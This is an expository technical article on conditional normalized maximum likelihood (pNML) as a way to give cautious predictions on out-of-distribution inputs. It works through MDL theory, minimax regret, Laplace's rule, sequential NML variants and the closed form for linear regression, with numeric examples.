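# Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) for uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs

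## The problem of confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) is a rule for predicting the label of a new input. It refits the model for each label the input could have and builds its prediction from those refits, whereas an ordinary classifier is fitted once to its training data and then applied to every new input. The rule comes from a branch of statistics that treats learning as data compression. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2018, mainly because it tends to give cautious predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Neural networks often make confident mistakes on such inputs.

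### What a classifier fits

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns probabilities for k possible labels, which sum to one. The classifier with parameters θ gives label y the probability p_θ(y|x). In a neural network, θ is all the weights. The model class is the set of conditional distributions p_θ(y|x) that training can choose from. In *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, Fogel and Feder (2018) point out a trade-off in choosing this class: a large class can capture almost any relation between inputs and labels, but a finite training set may then be too small to single out a good member.

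The likelihood of θ is the probability it gives to all n training labels together. For independent examples, this is the product of the probabilities it gives to each label. If a classifier gives the correct labels of three training examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its likelihood on those three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Training is a search for the parameters with the highest likelihood, and its result is the training fit, θ̂.

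In practice, people usually work with logarithms. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. With natural logarithms, the three examples above have log-losses of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69. These add up to 1.02, which is minus the logarithm of 0.36, the product of the three probabilities. So the parameters with the highest likelihood also have the lowest total log-loss. Log-loss is high for confident mistakes. It is 0.69 when the true label was given probability 0.5, 4.6 when it was given probability 0.01, and infinite when it was given probability zero.

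### Why a good fit can be confidently wrong elsewhere

Low log-loss on the training set constrains a classifier only near the training inputs. *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) gives an example with cars. If every training example of class 1 is a sedan and every example of class 2 is a large bus, a classifier can fit the data perfectly using either length or height. Given a limousine, the length-based classifier can confidently answer "bus", while the height-based one can confidently answer "sedan". The training data are consistent with both answers, but a single fitted model doesn't reveal this ambiguity because training selected only one of the two explanations.

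The usual way of turning scores into probabilities makes this worse. A two-label logistic regression computes a score s, proportional to the distance from the boundary between the labels, and outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If a point at some distance gets probability 0.88, a point twice as far away gets 0.98 and a point four times as far away gets 0.9997. Confidence is therefore highest far from the boundary, where there may be no training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, adds that training labels usually put probability one on a single class, so moving the output for that class closer to one always lowers the log-loss.

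Recent models still make this kind of error. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a case from Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), who showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, increasingly blurred copies of a photograph and asked where it was taken. The model named the right bridge in Kyoto from the sharp image, but answered Lake Como in Italy under heavier blur. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% over the whole series. This is only one photograph, and the confidence is a number the model wrote in its answer, not a probability from a classifier's output layer. But small classifiers show the same pattern. Valdenegro-Toro also shows a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, using Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over random deletions of the network's units. Some of the clothing pictures still got predictions with almost no uncertainty.

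### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. In the standard example, which *Socrates Loss* (2026) also uses, predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time. A classifier that gets only 70 out of 100 such predictions right is overconfident, and one that gets 97 right is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so nobody can check it on a single one.

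The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number. To compute it, one groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose half of the predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 5 points, or 0.05. The result depends somewhat on the choice of groups.

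A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't by itself make a classifier useful. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that gives every label 10% on every input is right 10% of the time and has an ECE of zero. This matters for judging CNML because a method that makes less confident predictions will tend to lower its ECE wherever accuracy drops sharply, whether or not it distinguishes hard inputs from easy ones.

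It is harder to get a good Brier score with hedged, uninformative predictions. The score is the squared difference between each label's predicted probability and its true value (one for the correct label, zero for the others), averaged over labels and then over inputs. Lower scores are better. A two-label prediction of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.04 if the first label is correct and 0.64 if the second is. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Some authors sum over labels instead of averaging, which multiplies the score by the number of labels, k.

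For the separate task of flagging OOD inputs, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that an uncertainty score ranks a random OOD input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9, the OOD input has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a score can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless as a probability.

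By these measures, calibration as well as accuracy gets worse on unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro repeats an experiment of Ovadia and colleagues (2019) that corrupts test images at five levels of severity. The ECE rises with severity on several datasets and for several methods of estimating uncertainty, because confidence does not fall in step with accuracy. It rises least for ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on OOD data.

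### Probabilities as code lengths

CNML approaches the problem from data compression, where code lengths use the same logarithm as the log-loss. Suppose someone wants to transmit a series of labels in binary, and the four possible labels have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream without separators. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the label's probability. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* sets out the general correspondence. Every probability distribution has a code of this kind with these lengths, up to rounding to whole bits, and every such code defines a distribution (possibly one that sums to less than one). If we ignore the rounding, as the theory does, log-loss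 and code length are the same quantity in different units. For example, a code length of 3 bits is a log-loss of 2.08 in natural logarithms.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes this a theory of learning. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. Grünwald illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 bits. A string that repeats 0001 can be compressed to a one-line program. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly cannot be compressed much, since any code fixed in advance shortens fewer than one in a million such strings by more than 20 bits. A string with four times as many zeros as ones needs about 7,200 bits under a code that exploits the imbalance. In each case the saving measures how much regularity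 there was to learn. Early versions of MDL described first a model and then the data with the model's help, so a more complicated model was preferred only if it shortened the description of the data by more than it added to the description of the model.

Later versions use a single code for a whole model class and judge it by its regret, which is the extra length it needs compared with the member of the class that fits the data best in hindsight. The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code has the smallest possible worst-case regret. It assigns each whole sequence of labels a probability proportional to the highest likelihood that any model in the class gives it, and *Theory as data compression* (2026) still describes it in these terms. This approach does not require a true distribution behind the data. Rissanen thought it a mistake to assume one, and Grünwald stresses that MDL methods keep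 their meaning when every model in the class is wrong. This makes the approach attractive for OOD inputs, because most guarantees in machine learning assume that test inputs come from the same source as the training data, whereas a worst-case regret over labels can be stated for any single input.

### The rule in words

CNML applies the same idea to a single new label. For each possible label, it adds the new input with that label to the training data, refits the model, and records the probability the refitted model gives that label. These probabilities generally add up to more than one, so CNML divides each by their sum.

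In a simple two-dimensional example, the training data are blue dots on the left and orange dots on the right, with a wide gap between them, and the model class is straight boundaries. A new point lands in the gap. The boundary fitted to the training data happens to fall a little to the right of the point, so the model classifies it as blue with probability 0.95, say. CNML refits the model with the new point included, once labelled blue and once labelled orange. The blue label shifts the boundary right, and the refitted model gives blue 0.99. The orange label shifts the boundary left, where it still separates all the old dots, and the refitted model gives orange 0.99. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.98, gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the new point lands in the middle of the blue dots instead, no straight boundary can classify it as orange without misclassifying its neighbours.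 The orange refit might give orange only 0.03, while the blue refit gives blue 0.99, so CNML assigns blue a probability of 0.97.

Like the point in the gap, the limousine can be fit with either label, because a refit model can classify it as a bus by its length or as a sedan by its height. *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020) frames CNML as the question "given the training data, which labels would make sense for this input?" The answer depends on the model class. A very flexible class can fit either label almost anywhere, so CNML returns an even split on ordinary inputs too. The refits also require a lot of computation when the model is a deep network.

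### Names and dates

Yuri Shtarkov published the NML distribution in 1987 for data compression, and Rissanen made it the centre of MDL theory in 1996. NML is awkward for prediction because it fixes the length of the sequence in advance. Its probabilities for sequences of length n and n + 1 are generally incompatible, so it gives no consistent probability for the next outcome. In *Conditional NML Universal Models* (2007), Rissanen and Roos avoided this problem by normalizing over the next outcome alone.

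Their formula is closely related to the rule above, but it compares the refits by the probability they give to the whole sequence, including the old data, whereas CNML as used here compares only the probabilities of the new label. Suppose a coin has landed heads on its only toss, and we want the probability that the next toss is heads. Refitting with a second head gives a coin that always lands heads, and refitting with a tail gives a fair coin. Comparing the probabilities of the new toss alone sets 1 against 1/2, so heads gets 2/3. Comparing the probabilities of the whole sequence sets 1 against 1/4, so heads gets 4/5. *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models* (Roos and Rissanen, 2008) reports the 4/5 figure and mentions the new-label-only version as an alternative. Grünwald's 2007 textbook on MDL also lists that version, which according to Zhou is called "CNML-3" there and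 "sNML-1" elsewhere.

Fogel and Feder brought the new-label-only version to supervised learning in 2018 and called it predictive normalized maximum likelihood, or pNML. In 2019, Bibas and colleagues applied it to linear regression and to deep networks, whose last layers they retrained. Zhou and Levine went back to the name CNML in 2020 and proposed an approximation for deep networks that takes less compute. CNML and pNML are the same rule. Papers use "sequential NML" sometimes for this rule and sometimes for the 2007 one.

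## The prediction rule and why it minimises worst-case regret

### NML for whole label sequences

Shtarkov's 1987 problem concerns a whole sequence of n labels. A forecaster chooses a distribution q over all possible sequences in advance, then incurs the log-loss of the sequence that occurs. In log-loss terms, the forecaster's regret against the best model in hindsight is

regret = log max_θ p_θ(y₁, …, yₙ) − log q(y₁, …, yₙ)

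If the labels belong to inputs, the forecaster knows the inputs beforehand and q only has to cover the labels.

No forecaster can have zero regret on every sequence. That would require q to equal the maximized likelihood of each sequence, and these likelihoods add up to more than one in any model class with more than one distribution. For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sequence 11 has a maximized likelihood of 1, from a coin that always lands heads. The sequence 00 also has 1, from a coin that always lands tails, and 10 and 01 have 1/4 each, from a fair coin. NML divides each of these by their total, 2.5, which gives probabilities of 0.4 for 11 and 00 and 0.1 for 10 and 01. Its regret is log 2.5 = 0.92 on all four sequences. A uniform distribution has zero regret on 10 and 01, but its regret on 11 and 00 is log 4 = 1.39.

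*Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard result that NML's regret over n labels is (d/2) log n plus a constant, for a smooth family with d parameters confined to a bounded region. The regret per label therefore goes to zero as n grows.

NML is hard to use, though. The total has one term for every possible sequence, which means 10^100 terms for 100 examples with ten possible labels. With continuous outcomes, the total is often infinite. The probability NML gives to the same start can also change with the length of the sequence, even for coin tosses. It gives the start 11 a probability of 0.4 in the two-toss problem, but in the three-toss problem the probabilities of 111 and 110 add up to 31/78, or about 0.397.

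### The rule for one new label

In supervised learning, the n training labels are known and only the label of the new input x is missing. Regret compares the loss on that label with the loss of a comparison model, so the best prediction depends on how we choose that model. Suppose we choose it from the class to fit the true label alone. If, for each of the k possible labels, some model in the class gives that label probability one at x, the comparison model's loss is always zero. The prediction that minimises worst-case regret is then 1/k on every label, whatever the training data.

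Fogel and Feder avoid this by making the comparator fit the training data as well. Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, lists the conditions: the comparator knows the true label, has to use a model from the class, and doesn't know which of the n + 1 examples is the test. It therefore fits all of them equally, and the result is the refitted model θ̂_y. (Whether this is the right benchmark is a separate question.) The CNML rule then has three steps:

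1. For each of the k labels y, find the parameters θ̂_y with the highest likelihood on the original n examples plus the pair (x, y).
2. Record p_θ̂_y(y|x), the probability that this refitted model gives to its own label, and ignore what it gives to the other labels.
3. Divide each recorded probability by their sum, Z.

As formulas:

θ̂_y = argmax_θ [ log p_θ(y|x) + Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) ]

q(y|x) = p_θ̂_y(y|x) / Z, where Z = Σ_y′ p_θ̂_y′(y′|x)

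For large models, this definition may not give y a single probability, because several parameter settings can fit the n + 1 examples equally well and still assign it different probabilities. Fogel and Feder suggest averaging over the tied models, or fixing one training procedure and using the model it converges to.

### Why no other prediction has a lower worst-case regret

If the true label is y, the regret of a prediction q is

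R(q, y) = log p_θ̂_y(y|x) − log q(y|x)

Substituting the CNML formula for q cancels the refitted model's probability and leaves log Z. This is the CNML regret Γ, and it is the same for every label.

Any other distribution r over the k labels must give at least one label a smaller probability than CNML does, because both distributions sum to one. If that label is the true one, the regret of r is larger than log Z. So r has a larger worst-case regret than CNML, and CNML is the only distribution that attains the minimum. This is called an equalizer argument, and it also proves Shtarkov's theorem when applied to whole sequences instead of labels.

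If the label is drawn at random from a distribution g that the forecaster knows, the worst-case expected regret is still log Z. The forecaster's best prediction is g, and its expected regret is log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of g from CNML, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The expected regret is therefore at most log Z, and it reaches log Z when g is the CNML distribution. Rissanen and Roos state this equality for their own version of the rule.

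The proof does not use the fact that θ̂_y maximizes the likelihood. It works for any fixed procedure that turns a data set into a model, including penalized fitting or a set number of gradient steps, as long as the regret is measured against the model that this procedure returns. Fogel and Feder propose this generalization, but under it some of the properties below no longer hold automatically.

### Properties of Z and Γ

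**Refitting with y never lowers the probability of y.** Write L(θ) for the likelihood of the n training labels. The refit maximizes the product of L(θ) and p_θ(y|x), so

L(θ̂_y) · p_θ̂_y(y|x) ≥ L(θ̂) · p_θ̂(y|x)

The training fit θ̂ has the highest training likelihood of any model in the class, so L(θ̂_y) can't exceed L(θ̂). Since the refit θ̂_y maximises the product of the training likelihood and the probability of y, it must give y at least as much probability as θ̂ does. Summing over the labels shows that Z is at least the sum of θ̂'s probabilities, which is one, so Γ ≥ 0.

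Fogel and Feder prove the same bound slightly differently, but one step of their proof can fail when there are three or more labels. They assume that the refit with y gives y at least as much probability as the refit with any other label does. Take a class of three models whose training likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 0.9 : 0.5. They give label A probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and label B probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Refitting with A selects the second model, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 is larger than the other models' 0.10 and 0.15. Refitting with B selects the third, which gives A a probability of 0.3, more than the 0.2 from A's own refit. The bound still holds, because the refit with y gives y at least as much probability as the training fit θ̂ does, provided the refits are true maxima. If an optimizer stops early, a refit can give y less probability than θ̂ did, and Z can then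 fall below one.

**Γ is at most log k.** Each of the k recorded probabilities is at most one, so their sum Z is at most k. Z equals k when every refit gives its own label probability one, which makes the CNML prediction uniform. The maximum Γ is 0.69 for two labels and 2.30 for ten. The point in the gap between the blue and orange dots had Z = 1.98, so its Γ was 0.683, almost the maximum. The point in the middle of the blue dots had Z = 1.02 and Γ = 0.02.

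**No label gets more than 1/Z**, because CNML divides a number no larger than one by Z. If Γ is 0.5, the most probable label gets at most e^(−0.5), or 61%. A high Γ therefore rules out a confident prediction, but a low Γ doesn't guarantee one, because Γ measures how far the missing label could move the model at x, not how random the label is. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, one more toss hardly moves the fit and Γ is about 0.001, but CNML still gives heads and tails about 50% each.

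**CNML's log-loss is Γ plus the refitted model's log-loss.** This is the definition of regret rearranged:

−log q(y|x) = Γ − log p_θ̂_y(y|x)

One can compute Γ before the label is known, and CNML's log-loss will be at least Γ. The other term, the loss of a model refitted with the correct label, depends on what that label is and can be large. If the point among the blue dots is orange, CNML's log-loss is 3.53, of which 0.02 is Γ and 3.51 is the refitted model's loss. A small Γ therefore means that CNML will do nearly as well as the refitted model, but both may still do badly.

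Because of the lower bound on the refits, CNML gives each label at least the training fit's probability for that label divided by Z. CNML's log-loss is therefore at most Γ higher than the training fit's. It can be far lower, because the training fit's log-loss has no upper limit.

### The coin model

The simplest case is a coin with unknown bias, where there are no inputs and the training fit is the observed share of ones. After 8 ones and 2 zeros, the training fit gives a one probability 0.8. Refitting with an extra one gives a one probability 9/11, and refitting with an extra zero instead gives a zero probability 3/11. These sum to Z = 12/11. Dividing by Z, CNML gives a one probability 9/12 = 0.75, and Γ = log(12/11) = 0.087.

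The training fit has a regret of 0.02 if the next toss is a one and 0.31 if it is a zero. CNML raises the regret on a one, the likelier outcome, somewhat in order to lower the regret on a zero. An even split raises the regret on a one much too far, to 0.49.

With s ones in n tosses, the refits are (s + 1)/(n + 1) for a one and (n − s + 1)/(n + 1) for a zero. They add up to (n + 2)/(n + 1), so

q(1) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

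This is Laplace's rule of succession, also called the add-one rule. It is usually explained as adding an imaginary one and an imaginary zero to the data and fitting once. Ollivier (2015) points out in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* that CNML reaches the same formula with a separate fit for each outcome. If all ten tosses were ones, CNML would give a zero on the next toss a probability of 1/12, whereas the training fit would give it no probability and risk an infinite loss. Γ would still be 0.087, because in this model it depends only on the number of tosses. For a die with k faces, the same calculation gives a face seen s times in n rolls a probability of (s + 1)/(n + k). With no data, that is 1/k, and Γ is at its maximum of log k.

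The coin prediction also depends on how much weight the new example gets relative to the training data. Fogel and Feder describe a family of rules that multiply the training data's log-likelihood by a weight λ in each refit. CNML, which counts the new example once, is the case λ = 1. As λ grows, the rule approaches the training fit, and at λ = 0 it ignores the training data. For 8 ones and 2 zeros, the probability of another one is (8λ + 1)/(10λ + 2), which gives 0.60 for λ = 0.1, 0.75 for λ = 1 and 0.77 for λ = 2. Fogel and Feder derive these rules from a comparator that can use any model whose training likelihood is above some cutoff, so λ reflects how strictly the training data restrict the choice.

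When the data include inputs, Γ depends on the input. Fogel and Feder simulated a class with a single barrier b on a line, where label 1 has one probability to the left of b and another to the right. The training inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average Γ was highest around the true barrier, where one more label can move the fitted barrier, and this region shrank as n grew. Elsewhere, each side of the barrier behaves like a separate coin. An input with m training examples on its side has Z of about (m + 2)/(m + 1), so when the barrier was off-centre, Γ was higher on the side with fewer examples.

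In this model class, Γ is the same for every input beyond the last training example, whether it lies at 1.1 or at 1,000, because each model makes the same prediction for all of them. So CNML doesn't automatically make less confident predictions far from the training data. It does so only if the class contains models that fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions for the distant input.

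### Weighting by the last label or by the whole sequence

In this notation, the 2007 rule of Rissanen and Roos normalizes the whole-sequence likelihood L(θ̂_y) · p_θ̂_y(y|x) in place of p_θ̂_y(y|x).

After two ones, refitting with a third gives a coin that always lands on one. Refitting with a zero gives a coin that lands on one two times in three. Those coins give their own new label probabilities of 1 and 1/3, so CNML gives another one 3/4. The likelihoods of the whole sequences are 1 for 111 and 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 for 110, so the 2007 rule gives another one 27/31, or 0.87. Roos and Rissanen list the values for longer runs:

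| Ones seen so far | Last-label weighting (CNML) | Whole-sequence weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 27/31 = 0.87 |
| 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 256/283 = 0.90 |

The factor L(θ̂_y) penalizes a label that the model can fit only by fitting the old data worse. It makes little difference for the point in the gap between the dots, where both refits still separate all the old data. For the point among the blue dots, however, the orange refit loses some accuracy on the neighbours, so whole-sequence weighting would push orange below the 3% it gets from CNML. CNML is more cautious in such cases because it does not penalize a label for this loss.

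Whole-sequence weighting minimizes the worst-case regret on all n + 1 labels together, while CNML minimizes it on the new label alone. The difference matters when a forecaster predicts a long series one label at a time. Roos and Rissanen cite a proof by Takimoto and Warmuth that for coin tosses, the total regret of whole-sequence weighting never exceeds ½ log(n + 1) + ½, which is 2.81 for 100 tosses. CNML can exceed this bound. It gives a run of 100 ones a probability of 1/101, so its total regret on that run is log 101 = 4.62.

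The rule does less well on runs like that, though. Rissanen and Roos compared several rules on binary strings of length 30, and Laplace's rule (CNML for coins) had by far the smallest regret except on strings that were nearly all ones or all zeros. They thought its advantage on the other strings was minor, because the lopsided strings are the ones that compress well. That reasoning applies to data compression, but not to a classifier that predicts labels for separate test inputs, always from the same training set, because the classifier isn't trying to minimise a cumulative loss.

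Exponential families are a broad group of models that includes coins, Gaussians and Poisson counts. For these models, *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation* (Kotlowski and Grünwald, 2011) proved that sequential NML has a total regret of (d/2) log n plus a constant, the same growth rate as full NML. Always predicting with the training fit does worse and requires the extra assumption that the data are bounded.

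The names for these rules are used inconsistently. Roos, Silander and colleagues describe both weightings in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models* and match them to the numbered variants in Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007). Grünwald covers conditional NML in the chapter on model classes for which the NML total is infinite, where conditioning on a few initial observations can make the total finite. Bartlett and colleagues use "CNML" for yet another rule, which takes an initial stretch of data as given and applies NML to the rest, up to a known final length.

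| What the rule normalizes | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Probability of the new label | CNML in Zhou and Levine; pNML in Fogel and Feder; sNML-1 in Roos and colleagues; CNML-3 in Grünwald's book |
| Likelihood of all labels up to the new one | conditional NML in Rissanen and Roos; sNML-2 in Roos and colleagues; CNML-2 in Grünwald's book; SNML in Bartlett and colleagues |
| Likelihood of all labels up to a fixed final length | CNML in Bartlett and colleagues |

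A theorem about "CNML" or "sequential NML" may therefore not apply to the rule that machine-learning papers use, so it helps to check the theorem's formula first.

### When the rules agree with Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction averages over all the models in the class, weighting each by its prior and by how well it fits the data. CNML uses no prior and doesn't average, but for coin flips the two methods can make the same predictions. CNML then gives Laplace's rule, as does Bayesian prediction with a prior that treats every bias of the coin as equally likely.

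The match isn't exact in general, but Ollivier proves that for exponential families, the average of the training fit and CNML equals the Bayesian prediction under the Jeffreys prior, up to an error of order 1/n². The Jeffreys prior is a standard default that doesn't depend on how one writes down the parameters. For the coin with 8 ones and 2 zeros, the average of 0.80 and 0.75 is 0.775. The exact Jeffreys prediction adds half a one and half a zero to the counts, which gives 8.5/11 = 0.773. The weight λ = 2 gives exactly the same formula. So with enough data, CNML moves away from the training fit in the same direction as the Jeffreys prediction and about twice as far.

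The same analysis shows where the caution comes from. To first order, CNML multiplies the training fit's probability for y by

1 + (S_y − d)/n

where d is the number of parameters and S_y measures how sensitive log p_θ(y) is to the parameters, scaled so that its average under the training fit is d. Labels with above-average sensitivity gain probability, and these are often the rare ones. In the coin example S is 4 for a zero and 0.25 for a one. The formula gives a zero 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26, against the exact value of 0.25. It also gives Z ≈ 1 + d/n, so Γ is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. That only holds when n is much larger than d.

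Hedayati and Bartlett proved in 2012 that whole-sequence weighting coincides with Bayesian prediction under the Jeffreys prior exactly when it is exchangeable, meaning that it gives the same probability to a series in any order. A Bayesian forecaster who treats the outcomes as independent draws from one unknown model is always exchangeable. Whole-sequence weighting is not exchangeable for coins. Predicting step by step, it gives 110 a probability of 1/2 × 4/5 × 4/31 = 0.0516 and 101 a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05, so no prior can reproduce it. Bartlett and colleagues then showed that, up to a change of variable, only three one-parameter exponential families make it exchangeable, namely Gaussians with known variance, Gamma distributions and the Tweedie 3/2 family. In these, looking one step ahead is as good as planning for the whole series. Harremoës (2013), in *Extendable MDL*, argues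 that where sequential NML and the Jeffreys prior give different predictions, a forecaster should normally prefer the Jeffreys prior.

The Gaussian case shows that these theorems don't carry over to CNML. Suppose the standard deviation is known to be 1, the mean is unknown, and there is a single observation, a. Refitting with a candidate value y puts the mean halfway between a and y. Whole-sequence weighting counts the misfit at both points and, after normalizing, gives a Gaussian centred on a with a standard deviation of 1.41, which is exactly the Jeffreys prediction. CNML counts only the misfit at y, so its prediction is a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.

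## How the rule behaves in linear and logistic regression

For linear regression, CNML has an exact formula, which shows how its uncertainty depends on where the new input lies. Logistic regression has no such formula, but in small worked examples, CNML's confidence can rise and then fall as an input moves away from the training data.

### Linear regression

In linear regression, the label is a number. The model predicts xᵀθ, the sum of the input's features weighted by θ, and assumes that labels scatter around this prediction with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ. The parameters with the highest likelihood are therefore those with the smallest sum of squared errors. *A New Look at an Old Problem* (Bibas, Fogel and Feder, 2019) derives the CNML prediction for this model.

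Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let ŷ = xᵀθ̂ be the training fit's prediction at the new input x. By a standard formula for updating least squares, adding the example (x, y) changes the parameters to

θ̂_y = θ̂ + (XᵀX)⁻¹x · (y − ŷ)/(1 + h), where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Statisticians call h the leverage of x. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ gives the refit's prediction at x, which is ŷ + (y − ŷ) · h/(1 + h). The refit therefore moves the prediction a fraction h/(1 + h) of the way from the old prediction ŷ to the new label y, and leaves an error of (y − ŷ)/(1 + h).

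Suppose there is one feature and no constant term, so every model is a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and each label equals its input. The training fit has slope 1, and the squared inputs add up to 10, so h = x²/10. A new example at x = 1 with label 12 misses the line by 11. The refit has slope 2, predicts 2 and still misses by 10. A new example at x = 10 with label 21 also misses by 11, and the refit again has slope 2. But it predicts 20 and misses by only 1, because the same change in slope moves the prediction ten times as far at x = 10 as at x = 1.

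CNML records the density that each refit gives its own label:

p_θ̂_y(y|x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²(1 + h)²))

As a function of y, this is a bell curve as tall as the model's usual one but 1 + h times as wide. With a continuous label, Z is the area under this curve instead of a sum, so

Z = 1 + h and Γ = log(1 + h)

Dividing by Z gives a Gaussian with mean ŷ and standard deviation (1 + h)σ. CNML therefore makes the same point prediction as the training fit and only widens the spread around it. The conclusion of the paper by Bibas and colleagues describes the variance as growing by the factor Z, but in the paper's formula the standard deviation grows by that factor. The Gaussian with one observation in the previous section is the case h = 1, which is why its CNML standard deviation was 2. Γ has no upper limit here because the limit of log k applies only to a finite number of labels.

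### What leverage depends on

Leverage depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Γ is therefore the same whether the labels fall exactly on a line or follow an obvious curve, so it cannot be used to detect that a straight line is the wrong model.

The value of h depends on the direction of x as well as its length. Bibas and colleagues rewrite h as a sum over perpendicular directions. Each term is the squared length of x in that direction, divided by n times the mean square of the training inputs in the same direction. Suppose 100 training inputs have a mean square of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A new input 3 units out along the first direction has h = 9/400 and Γ = 0.02. The same distance along the second gives h = 9 and Γ = 2.30. Bibas and colleagues argue that even a model with more parameters than examples can predict well for inputs that lie mostly in well-covered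 directions.

The average of h over the training inputs is exactly the number of parameters, d, divided by the number of examples, n. This agrees with the general estimate Γ ≈ d/n when n is much larger than d.

Γ also depends on the choice of features. In the example with four training inputs, Γ is zero at x = 0, although the nearest training input is one unit away, because every line in the class passes through the origin. Adding a constant and a squared term to the model raises h at x = 10 from 10 to about 1,066, and Γ from 2.40 to 6.97, because the training data constrain a parabola's value at x = 10 much less than they constrain the value of a line through the origin.

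Bibas and colleagues plotted Γ for polynomials fitted to a few random points between −1 and 1. Γ was low near the training points and rose with distance from them. With ten points and a small penalty on the coefficients, this held even for a degree-ten polynomial, which has eleven coefficients.

### Comparison with a Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which treats all parameter values as equally likely, also predicts a Gaussian centred on ŷ. Its variance has two parts, σ² from the noise and hσ² from uncertainty about the line, so its standard deviation is √(1 + h)σ. For the four training inputs above, the two predictions compare as follows:

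| x | h | Γ | CNML standard deviation | Bayesian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1σ | 1.05σ |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.9σ | 1.4σ |
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 11σ | 3.3σ |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 1,001σ | 32σ |

When h is small, CNML adds about 2hσ² of variance, twice the hσ² that the Bayesian prediction adds. This agrees with Ollivier's result that the Jeffreys prediction lies about halfway between the training fit and CNML, since the Jeffreys prior is flat in this model. When h is large, the halfway result no longer holds, and the CNML prediction is far wider than the Bayesian one.

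If the linear model is correct, the Bayesian interval has the right width. At x = 10, its 95% interval is ŷ ± 6.5σ, which contains the label in 95% of repeated samples. CNML's interval is ŷ ± 21.6σ, which would contain the label almost every time. Judged by calibration, CNML is badly underconfident here, and its average log-loss is 0.74 higher than that of the Bayesian prediction.

In return, CNML limits the regret from large errors. Its regret at x = 10 is 2.40 whatever the label is. The Bayesian prediction's regret is half that if the label equals ŷ, but it grows with the square of the label's distance from ŷ and exceeds CNML's when that distance is more than 5.4σ. Under a correct linear model, this happens about one time in ten.

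It can happen far more often when the model is wrong outside the range of the training data. Suppose that labels follow the line up to x = 2 and then stay at 2, with σ = 0.5. The four training examples don't show this change. All three methods predict 10 at x = 10, so a label of 2 is a miss of 16σ. The log-loss is 128 for the training fit, 13.1 for the Bayesian method and 3.7 for CNML. Whether CNML's extra width seems justified therefore depends on how much one trusts the line beyond the data.

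### Adding a penalty to linear regression

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared error, which favours small weights. If the refits use the same penalty, the formulas above still hold with XᵀX + λI in place of XᵀX, where I is the identity matrix, and with ŷ taken from the penalized fit. The penalty lowers leverage, and therefore Γ, at every input. A lower Γ doesn't mean the prediction has improved, because the benchmark refits are penalized too.

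Bibas also studied a variant that multiplies each refit's recorded density by a factor that shrinks as the refit's weights grow. This changes the point prediction as well as the spread. With the four training inputs and λ = 1, ridge regression predicts 0.91 at x = 1 and 9.1 at x = 10, while the variant predicts 0.82 and 4.5. At x = 10, fitting a large label requires a steep slope, so the factor lowers that label's density and pulls the prediction towards zero.

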